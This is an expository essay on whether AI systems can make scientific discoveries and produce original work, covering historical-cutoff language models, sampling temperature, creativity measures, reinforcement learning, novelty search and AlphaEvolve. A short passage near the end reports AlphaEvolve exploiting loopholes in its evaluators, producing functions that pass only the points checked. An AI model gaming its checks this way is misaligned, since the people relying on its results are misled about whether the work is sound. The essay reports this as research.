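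*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes an experiment by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues. They gave a model of orbital motion many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, to see whether it would arrive at the law of gravity. The model did learn something, but it produced a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong. So learning from orbits does not guarantee finding the law behind them. A language model has more to work with than this specialised model did, because its training data includes accounts of how people discovered such laws, and it can write code to test an equation on every system at once.

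Mullainathan does not think AI is limited to old ideas. In May 2026, AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called the refutation a real conceptual advance that introduced small new abstractions, although it also drew on ideas already in the literature.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that a predictor can go beyond its data. The researchers trained language models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. The models recovered some of the correct answers exactly, though these answers all dated from after their training data ended.

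Their theory of why this works starts with facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 10,000 documents state one fact each, and 2,000 of those facts appear only once, then the chance that the next document states an unfamiliar fact is about 2,000/10,000, or 20%. A model whose probabilities match the data should therefore put about 20% of its probability on statements it has never seen. Earlier work by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala assumed that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, in which case nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. Uzunoglu and colleagues add a frontier of unseen statements that the data makes plausible without settling them. If a model's guesses on the frontier are true with average probability γ, then

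discoveries / falsehoods = γ / (1 − γ)

The expected number of falsehoods per discovery is one when γ = 1/2 and nine when γ = 1/10. In experiments with two families of models, training on more facts that appear only once led to more discoveries. The effect weakened when repeated training made the models' probabilities less accurate.

This fits Popper's picture quite well, because the models make bold guesses, many of which are false, and something else has to weed out the false ones. It also counts against the claim that a predictor can only repeat its data. However, a new formula for a material is an answer in a format the researchers chose, and it does not explain why the material behaves as it does.

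*InquiTree* (2026) used a test closer to ordinary research, giving AI agents problems from 30 scientific papers. The agents did worse on papers published after their training data ended. The paper concludes that they retrieve and combine knowledge well but cannot yet extend it reliably. The gap suggests that memory inflated their scores on the older papers, though the newer papers may also be harder. Lower scores on new problems also don't show that the agents can't solve any of them.

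### Einstein's discoveries as a test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that an AI system could not pass by recalling the answer from its training data. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he suggested training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI", he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. In another version, the system is trained only on what people knew in 1901 and has to arrive at special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905.

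虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, predicts that AI would fail this second version. It argues that a model's training text sets its standard for what is reasonable, so it would look for a solution that kept absolute time. But the texts available in 1901 contained different views of time. Ernst Mach had attacked Newton's absolute time in 1883, and in 1898 Poincaré had questioned what it means for distant events to happen at the same moment.

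Several groups have built language models with a historical cutoff. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained one, Machina Mirabilis, on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that the physics of the time could not explain. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that he trained with reinforcement learning to reason about such contradictions. 张 reports that the model once described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. It did not develop the idea, and most of its answers failed. It also did not arrive at general relativity, although Hla had given it the thought experiment about the lift, which Zahavy considers the decisive step. The remark about pulses is weak evidence of discovery because someone who already knew the right answer had to pick it out.

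For special relativity, the best match to Hassabis's conditions is another of Hla's models, *GPT-1905*. It has 3.29 billion parameters, and its training text includes Lorentz's theory of the electron but none of Einstein's 1905 papers.

In the largest of these projects, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. That cutoff is too late for a test on relativity, but they hope to test whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Sikorsky patented in 1935. So far they have tried teaching models with this cutoff to program. Given a few examples in Python, a language from 1991, and a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, one model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. All of the models'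 correct programs were about this simple.

Keeping later information out of the training text is difficult. Old books come with modern introductions, and archives contain wrong dates. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. It measures how probable the description of each event is under a model and tests whether the model can recall the event. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. Even a correct answer about an earlier event may also come from a modern account of it. A success on Hassabis's test would be hard to trust without checks like these.

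The failures so far are not very informative either, because the models are so small. Felin and Holweg put the training data of leading models in early 2024 at about 13 trillion tokens. That is 50 times as much as talkie had and nearly 600 times the 22 billion used for Hla's model with the 1900 cutoff. Nobody would expect a modern model as small as these to discover new physics. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But there may not be enough old text to train a model as strong as those of late 2026 in the usual way.

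Einstein came up with new explanations from far less data than Hla's 22 billion tokens. Reading that many would take a person about 280 years at 9,000 words an hour, day and night.

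## How original the output of language models is

Critics who doubt that prediction can lead to a theory like Einstein's often make a broader objection to everything a language model writes, including slogans and bedtime stories. They argue that a model should favour common phrases and ideas over original ones, because training rewards it for giving high probability to real text. *Assistance not usurpation* calls the result an "insurmountable novelty ceiling". Keon, Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Galton's Law of Mediocrity*, compare it to regression to the mean, as when very tall parents tend to have children closer to average height.

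Keon and colleagues asked several models to shorten 1,045 advertising ideas. The metaphors and jokes disappeared before the facts about the product. An advertisement that compared hidden road users to "tree people" became a plain sentence about car sensors. When the models expanded the shortened versions, they added new wording but did not recover the originality. This is weak evidence of a limit on models' originality, because a person cutting an advertisement to one sentence would probably drop the joke too, and nobody could reconstruct the "tree people" comparison from the shortened version.

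### Sampling and temperature

Language models are trained to predict how likely each possible next word is, not to write the most likely word every time. If people end a sentence with "mat" 64% of the time, the best prediction gives "mat" a probability of 64%. A program that draws words at the predicted rates will then write something else 36% of the time.

Engineers can change these rates with a setting called temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

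qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Here is an invented example for the word after "The cat sat on the":

| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 85.3% | 64% | 44.4% |
| sofa | 13.0% | 25% | 27.8% |
| piano | 1.7% | 9% | 16.7% |
| wrench | 0.02% | 1% | 5.6% |
| cloud | 0.02% | 1% | 5.6% |

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Near 0, the program always writes "mat", which engineers call greedy decoding. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 nearly doubles the chance of "piano", an unusual but sensible word, but it makes the nonsensical "cloud" more than five times as likely. If every word in a fifty-word passage carried the same risk, the chance that the passage contained neither of the two nonsensical words would be 36% at a temperature of 1 and 0.3% at a temperature of 2.

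Many programs therefore discard the least likely words before sampling the next word. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps the most likely words until their combined probability reaches 90%. In this example it keeps "piano" and removes "wrench" and "cloud".

Low temperatures push a model towards ordinary text, and reinforcement learning from human ratings can too if the raters prefer conventional answers. But engineers choose both after the model has learned to predict.

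### Cropley's bound

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, turned the objection into a formula in 2025. As Dolan (2025) explains in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, Cropley defines creativity as effectiveness multiplied by novelty. He assumes that a likelier word is more effective and less novel. If effectiveness is the word's probability p and novelty is 1 − p, then

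creativity = p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)²

A square is never negative, so the score peaks at 0.25, when p is one half. In the table above, at T = 1, "mat" scores 0.23, "piano" 0.08 and "cloud" 0.01. Cropley places 0.25 at the boundary between amateur and professional creativity. He told the University of South Australia (2025) that a skilled writer can occasionally produce something truly original and effective, but that an LLM "never will."

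The algebra is correct, but it also applies to people. A poet's words have probabilities too, so none of them could score above 0.25 either. People can score higher only if we let effectiveness and novelty vary independently, and doing the same for models would remove their limit too. Probability is also a poor measure of effectiveness. "Mat" is seven times as likely as "piano" in the table, but it would not be seven times as good in a story about a musician's cat.

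Cropley's formula is also hard to extend from single words to whole works. Suppose a poem has 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half. The probability of the whole poem is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰, so almost certainly nobody has written it before. The formula would give the poem a novelty of nearly 1 and an effectiveness of nearly 0, however good it was. An original line can also consist entirely of very common words, such as the four different words in "To be, or not to be".

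Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested how well unusual wording predicts creativity. They asked 26 professional writers to read passages by people and language models, and collected 8,618 ratings of short expressions. An expression counted as creative if the professional reading it found that it was original, made sense and fitted the passage. The researchers also used trillions of tokens of training text to calculate how predictable each expression's wording was.

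Writers were more likely to find an expression creative if its wording was unusual. An increase of one standard deviation in unusualness nearly doubled the odds. But the writers rejected about 91% of the expressions in the most unusual quarter, and about a quarter of the expressions they found creative were more predictable than average. One of these was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a writer praised for showing the narrator's emotional distance.

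### Planning the punchline

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a more specific weakness in next-token training. They give the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but whoever invents the riddle has to think of it first, because it connects shoes with spies.

Their artificial version uses a network in which each "parent" has many "children". The model trains on examples that each list two children and then the parent they share, and it has to produce new examples of the same kind. Its score is the share of its outputs that are correct, absent from the training data and different from one another.

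Next-token training lets the model predict the parent easily from the two children before it, so it doesn't teach the model to choose the parent first. The model must instead learn which children can follow each other. If ten parents have 100 children each, there are 1,000 links between parents and children but 99,000 ordered pairs of siblings.

The researchers removed the shortcut by also training the model to predict all the tokens at once, without seeing the earlier ones. This raised the score of a 2-billion-parameter Google model nearly fivefold on the task and on a similar one about triangles. Most of the failures under next-token training were copies of training examples.

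The researchers also found a source of variety other than temperature. They put a meaningless random string before each training example and a new one before each request. The outputs then varied even under greedy decoding, and they do not know why.

This is good evidence that next-token training can be an inefficient way to learn to plan, but it does not show a limit on how well models trained this way can learn to do it. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with more data. A model that writes notes before it answers could also write down "sneakers" first and then compose the riddle. Nagarajan and colleagues did not test this, and they doubt that writing out candidates would be efficient when there are very many.

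### Pictures made from patches

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To make a picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in small steps. A model that learned this task perfectly from a finite collection of pictures could only reproduce those pictures, because every step would pull the image towards one of them. In practice, diffusion models make new pictures all the time.

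*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains how simpler diffusion models produce new images. A convolutional network adjusts each part of a picture using only a small area around it, and it treats similar patches alike wherever they are. Different parts of the picture can therefore come to match pieces of different training pictures.

In their simplest example, the training set has one black picture and one white one. A perfect learner could make only those two, but a learner that looks at squares of 3 by 3 pixels can make any picture in which every pixel matches the majority colour of the square around it. One such picture has black and white stripes two pixels wide. The number of such pictures grows exponentially with their size.

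Kamb and Ganguli used this theory to calculate what images trained networks would produce from particular patterns of noise. For the best network on each of four sets of small images, the calculation explained about 95% of the variation in a typical image. It also predicted trousers with three legs, which appear because, late in the process, the network fills in each area without information about how many legs the rest of the image has.

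These image models produce original output because they don't meet their training target perfectly, so a system trained to match its data can return something other than that data. But this is what Boden calls combinational creativity, which combines existing pieces, and a mosaic of black and white patches never contains a grey pixel. The theory also fits less well when a network can connect distant parts of a picture, as language models do with distant parts of a text.

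### Similar answers from different models

A model may write a good metaphor but give the same one to everybody who asks. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured this lack of variety in more than 70 language models. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 answers to each, and compared the answers by cosine similarity. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

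The outputs of different models also resembled each other, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared different ideas in answer to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of their similarity remains unexplained.

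They also rejected the claim that metaphors about time fall into two clusters, rivers and weavers. Of the original answers they relabelled, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving, which hardly makes the models look more varied. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so it was an unusually favourable example for the claim that models give similar answers.

Neither study has a human comparison, so nobody knows whether people would do better. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but dropped them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. People might also often compare time to a river, since the metaphor is very old.

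Better prompts help somewhat. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers when a model was told to work out what most models would say and then do something else, or to write as a poet known for startling images. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Franceschelli and Musolesi point out that the least obvious outputs still depend on careful prompting, so some of the credit belongs to the person who wrote the prompt.

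### Whether reinforcement learning widens the range

Reinforcement learning could lead a model to solutions that nobody has written down, or make it repeat the few that score well. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a base model, before reinforcement learning, has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on a single attempt. Its pass@1 (the average chance of solving a problem in one attempt) is 5%, and its pass@100 (the same chance given 100 attempts) is over 99%. After reinforcement learning, it solves six of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 rises to 54% because it is much more reliable on those six, but its pass@100 falls to 60% because it can no longer solve the other four.

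In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models solved more when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made it easier to find solutions the models could already reach but did not add new ones.

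*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disagrees, arguing that more attempts give a base model more chances to reach the right answer by bad reasoning. When the reasoning also had to be correct, reinforcement learning helped at every number of attempts. But lucky guesses cannot explain all of the earlier result, because Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in one test and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) notes that later studies found the range widening in some subjects and shrinking in others. It also objects that pass@k at large k gives full credit for a solution that hardly ever appears.

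One reason training may not reach new solutions is that a common method compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) got around this by first giving the model a few worked solutions from a teacher to problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability. Across five small models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that training can widen the range of problems a model can solve, although much of the gain may come from the teacher's solutions.

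The more recent studies also suggest that narrowing is common but partly avoidable. *EliteReplay* (2026) reports that standard methods kept 30% to 39% of the base model's correct strategies on two tests, while a method designed to preserve different solutions kept at least 60%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do, but its experiment used only 30 problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems the base model solves only occasionally.

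Saying that a solution was "already in" the base model can also mislead, since every solution has some probability, and making an extremely unlikely solution likely is a real gain. This objection does not undermine the result of Yue and colleagues, because they got the solutions from the base models within a realistic number of attempts. However, their result covers only fairly small models and the training methods of the time.

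### Comparisons with people

Psychologists often measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas, by asking for unusual uses of an object such as a brick. PsyPost's *Despite the hype, generative AI hasn't outshined humans in creative idea generation* describes an analysis that combined 115 comparisons between people and AI from 17 experiments. The experiments date from January 2022 to January 2025, so they provide little evidence about the models of late 2026.

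More capable models are not necessarily better at divergent thinking. In *CreativityPrism*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models eight creative tasks. The largest models led the smaller ones by about 15% in writing and logical reasoning, but had no significant advantage in divergent thinking.

In fiction, how well language models do depends on which writers they are compared with. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories from an online collection of amateur writing with 100 stories by five language models. Readers who did not know who had written each story gave the human stories an average of 3.16 out of 5 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rated the two groups about equally original.

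Saakyan and colleagues set a higher standard by comparing models with fiction from the *New Yorker* and using professional writers as judges. The odds of an expression counting as creative were about half as high for OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude 4.1 as for a human writer. The two results are compatible if the models write about as creatively as keen amateurs but less creatively than leading authors. Cropley put the ceiling for models near that level, although his formula does not explain it. The comparison with professionals used only five passages from each of these models, and both models are now more than a year old.

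Researchers disagree about how original language models' research ideas are. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues found that expert reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. Nagarajan and colleagues cite later work which found that such ideas tend to restate existing ones in new words. Both findings could be right, because reviewers can judge novelty only against the research they know.

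Ratings of single answers also don't measure variety. If a million people ask a model for a story, they may all get good stories that are much alike. A measure of variety, however, can mistakenly count nonsense. *Creative Priming* (2026) avoids this by discarding poor or commonplace answers and measuring the spread of the rest. One answer per question is also too little to judge a model's quality. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) warn that answers from the same model vary so much that a small sample can greatly overstate or understate its creativity.

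### What the tests miss

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many studies use automatic scores. Tutone and colleagues compared several of these scores with their readers' ratings and found almost no agreement. The Creativity Index, which gives higher scores to wording that does not appear in a large collection of existing text, had a correlation of 0.07 with the readers' ratings of creativity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) suggests that this is because the index mainly measures variety of vocabulary, while researchers often express new ideas in formulaic language. In its tests, accepted research papers used more stock sentence patterns than rejected ones.

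A language model did not do much better as a judge in Tutone and colleagues' study. It gave every AI story a perfect 5 for creativity and the human stories an average of 4.90. Among the human stories, its surprise scores had a correlation of only 0.01 with the readers'. Its creativity ratings followed the amount of detail most closely, while the readers cared more about novelty, surprise and value. A developer who trained a model to raise these ratings might get longer descriptions instead of better ideas.

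Some automatic judges are better. Hou and colleagues checked theirs against trained researchers and subject experts before using them. Saakyan and colleagues found that a language model's novelty ratings agreed with expert preferences better than a count of rare word sequences did. These checks support each judge only on the tasks it was tested on, since a judge that can detect novel phrases may still fail to detect novel plots.

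Tutone and colleagues point out that nobody has proved that divergent thinking tests measure creativity, even in humans. Someone who thinks of twenty uses for a brick may never write a good novel. As with the uses of a screwdriver, a language model's answers may also have been in its training text, which developers often do not publish, so outsiders cannot check.

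## Whether a system trained to a fixed goal can find its own problems

Researchers set the tasks for both the people and the models in these comparisons. Deutsch thinks that choosing the task is the part of thinking that AI lacks, and that training a system towards a fixed goal takes it further from that ability.

### Deutsch on chess and disobedience

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch starts with how chess programs work. Every position leads to a tree of possible continuations, and the program searches for a branch that ends in checkmate, or at least a draw. The tree is far too big to search completely. Deutsch says that every improvement since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from narrowing the search further to the branches most likely to lead to the goal.

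A person playing chess may decide to make an interesting move instead of a winning one, or get bored and invent a new game. A chess program cannot have these ideas, because its designers improved it by excluding everything that does not help it win. A general intelligence would need to be capable of them. Deutsch therefore thinks that AGI researchers must drop the technique of "defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it". In his view, objectives are ideas like any others, and a thinker creates and revises them during the search. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarises a talk in which Deutsch went further and called AI, as a computer program, "the opposite of AGI".

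Deutsch's complaint describes chess programs well, but language models less well. A single language model can play chess, suggest a more amusing move or write the rules of a new game, because its training text covers all of these. Reinforcement learning can narrow a model's range of answers, but its developers did not build it by removing every thought that wasn't about winning. Deutsch can still object that the model usually invents a game because a user asked for one.

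Deutsch's own account of human origins also raises a difficulty. He believes that the human brain evolved because faithfully copying complex skills was so useful, and that innovation brought almost no advantage for hundreds of thousands of years. If so, selection for copying produced creatures that can choose their own goals, and training towards some other goal might do the same by accident. Deutsch could reply that natural selection has no fixed target, since what helps an animal reproduce changes with its rivals and surroundings. But when he considers evolving an AGI from ape-like programs in a virtual world, he objects mainly that success would involve vast suffering, not that the experiment could never succeed.

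### Solving quantum gravity

If an AGI has no fixed goal, there is no list of correct outputs to check it against. Deutsch compares testing for AGI to making disobedience a school subject, with lessons and an exam. A pupil who earned extra credit for staying away would still be doing what the school wanted. He also rejects Turing's proposal to see whether a judge can tell a machine from a person in conversation, because the judge has to be able to think and because a program that fools the judge for longer is not necessarily closer to being a person. Deutsch expects people to recognise an AGI when they see one, but he doubts that this will help them build it.

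At an event in Berlin in September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put a possible test of general intelligence to Deutsch, who joined live from Oxford, according to Telecomlive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*. Altman asked him to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would unite quantum mechanics with general relativity. The model could also describe how it did so and "why it decided to work on that", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*. Asked whether that would show general intelligence, Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes", according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

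Deutsch's answer fits his earlier view better than it seems. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations. So he wants evidence of how the model came to the problem, and a correct theory alone would not provide it.

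That history would be hard to establish. A language model can write a convincing account of why it chose a problem even if the account is false, so someone would have to compare it with records of what the model did. Choosing quantum gravity also takes little judgement, because it is among the most famous open problems in physics. The AI systems that have solved Erdős's problems were also working on questions he had posed. It would be better evidence of the ability Deutsch has in mind if a model posed a question that no physicist had considered and physicists then spent years on it.

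### Steps that do not look like progress

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, make a related argument that experiments can test. They think that pursuing an ambitious goal directly can prevent a search from reaching it, because the necessary steps often do not resemble the goal. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers out. You have to push your fingers further in first, and a program that rewarded only outward movement would reject that step. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that measuring closeness to a goal becomes less useful for guiding the search as the goal becomes more ambitious.

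Lehman and Stanley work on evolutionary search, the method of repeated scoring and random change that Pereira and Cardoso's horse-and-bird program used. The score normally measures progress towards a goal. In novelty search, it measures how different a candidate's behaviour is from what the search has already produced. They tried this on simulated robots in a maze, each steered by a small neural network:

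1. A person decides what counts as behaviour. Here it is the place where the robot ends up when its time runs out.
2. The program runs each robot and records where it ends up.
3. It compares that place with those of the current robots and of an archive of earlier robots that were unusual in their day. The novelty score is the average distance to the k nearest of these.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the robot's behaviour goes into the archive.
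5. The program copies the robots with the highest scores, makes random changes to their networks, and returns to step 2.

The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only in order to know when to stop. The novelty of a robot x is

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

where μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours and dist is the squared straight-line distance. Lehman and Stanley used k = 15, but k = 2 is enough for an example. Suppose earlier robots ended at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the goal is at (0, 3), behind a wall. One new robot ends at (1, 1) and another at (4, 3). The first is closer to the goal, so a goal-driven search prefers it. But its novelty is only 1, while the second robot's is (18 + 20) / 2 = 19. Novelty search therefore copies the robot that has gone away from the dead end.

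The table shows how many runs found a robot that could reach the goal:

| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze with outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Goal-driven search | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Random selection | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tried |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and goal-driven search about 56,000. In the hard maze, goal-driven search worked no better than choosing robots at random.

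Novelty search also did better than goal-driven search at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Its robots covered 4.0 metres on average in 15 seconds, against 2.9 metres, and its best robot covered 13.7 metres against 6.8. At first, the program rewards a robot for falling over in a new way. Once the search has found the simple ways of falling, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

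Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to mislead a robot that heads straight for the goal. A score based on distance along the route through the maze would have misled the robot much less, so the experiment is evidence against a bad measure of progress, not against having a goal at all. But a programmer has to know the route to write that better score, and nobody knows the route to a goal such as a theory of quantum gravity.

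### Where novelty search fails

The last column of the table shows the main weakness of novelty search. With two outer walls removed, a robot can wander off into empty space, and each new direction counts as novel. Goal-driven search did no better there, so neither method is a reliable substitute for the other.

*Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) found a similar problem with groups of robots that had to share a charging station. When the measure of behaviour included extra features, such as how much the robots moved, the search could explore those features without any robots surviving. With only the two features most relevant to the task, it found solutions as good as those of goal-driven search, and a greater variety of them. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) addresses the problem by adding back a score for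 the task. Lehman and Stanley also suggest combining novelty search with goal-driven search, because novelty search does not reward refining a solution once it has found one.

The results of novelty search therefore depend heavily on what counts as behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley defined it as the robot's distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because robots in quite different places could count as behaving the same. *Agent Spaces* (2021) objects that the whole exploration depends on the beliefs of the person who chooses the definition. By Deutsch's standard, novelty search still has a predetermined objective, even though the behaviour that scores well keeps changing as the archive grows.

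Novelty search also cannot identify which novelties are interesting. Lehman and Stanley point out that it could go on forever producing robots that stop in slightly different parts of the maze, which would not impress anyone. Lenat's program AM had the same problem with mathematical concepts, which he tried to solve with hand-written rules.

### AlphaEvolve

Language models offer another way to guide such a search. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name that uses them to make more sensible changes than random ones. The user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores any candidate program. In each round, AlphaEvolve prompts a language model with some earlier programs from a database and their scores. The model proposes a change to the code, the evaluator scores the new program, and AlphaEvolve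 adds it to the database.

AlphaEvolve's database also has to keep the search varied. Its design draws on one method that keeps the best candidate of each kind and another that evolves several populations separately. A mediocre but unusual program can survive long enough to lead to a better one. Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results on the target measure, perhaps because the language model saw more varied examples. That finding agrees with Lehman and Stanley's argument, although AlphaEvolve never abandons its objective.

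AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying two four-by-four matrices (grids of numbers). The usual method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method at two levels multiplies four-by-four matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve wrote a search program that found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. One of its scheduling rules recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

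In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. One concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a space with finitely many points. AlphaEvolve found a general way to construct small ones, another AI system proved a formula for their size, and a third put the proof into a form that a proof checker could verify. For a related kind of set, AlphaEvolve's construction was not the best possible, but the mathematicians used it as a starting point for a better one, which led to a new paper by Tao.

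The researchers judge that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but would have taken people too long to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for a problem that requires deep new insight. It did much better with an expert's advice. On one problem, it was stuck at a weak result until the researchers told it that a stronger one was possible, and it then improved immediately.

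Several successors use the same kind of loop. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports uses in DNA sequencing, electricity grids and quantum computing. On one grid problem, the system helped raise the rate at which a neural network found workable solutions from 14% to 88%.

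AlphaEvolve shows that a search with a fixed score can find things nobody knew, but it does not choose what to look for. In a diagram by Novikov and colleagues, the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out "How?". The human's part can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide the system to valid solutions.

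### New goals as a means to an old one

A system with a fixed goal may still set itself smaller goals along the way. Suppose engineers train a model to win thousands of unfamiliar games. A model that tries out each control before playing will score higher than one that does not, so training will encourage experiments even though nobody rewards curiosity directly. The notes that GPT-6 Astra kept on the controls in ARC-AGI-3 fit this pattern.

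AlphaEvolve is a modest example. Georgiev and colleagues usually asked it for programs that would improve on the best construction so far. Early in a run, it tended to produce programs that searched broadly, and later in the run, programs that made fine adjustments. Nobody had specified this change, but it helped to raise the score.

The same pressure can produce goals the designers do not want. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in its evaluators. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks only certain points, a program can score well with a function that is negative between those points.

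Deutsch could object that all of these smaller goals serve an end that the system cannot reject, whereas a person can give up chess. That difference is real, but it matters less for discovery, because work towards a fixed end can raise questions that remain worth studying after that end is reached. Attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem helped to create algebraic number theory, which mathematicians now study for its own sake. We can only find out whether AI systems produce questions of that quality by examining the ones they produce.

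### Whether AI systems ask good questions

AI agents can already pick a research question and carry it through to a finished paper. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), they did so five times in a row without research input from people. But they were working under instructions to apply a new technology to a social problem, and they kept returning to a small set of well-documented public data. People have yet to evaluate the five papers, so the experiment does not show whether the questions were good.

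*IntelliAsk* (2026) did ask experts, but about the smaller task of asking questions about an existing paper, as a reviewer would. Four experts judged each question, without knowing who had written it, on whether it showed effort, used evidence and was grounded in the paper. Questions by human reviewers averaged 1.57 out of 3, those by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.60, and those by a model trained with reinforcement learning to ask better questions 0.66. A standard model with the same number of parameters as the trained one scored 0.05. Training towards a fixed reward can therefore improve the questions a model asks, contrary to what Deutsch's argument suggests, though all the models scored well below the human reviewers.

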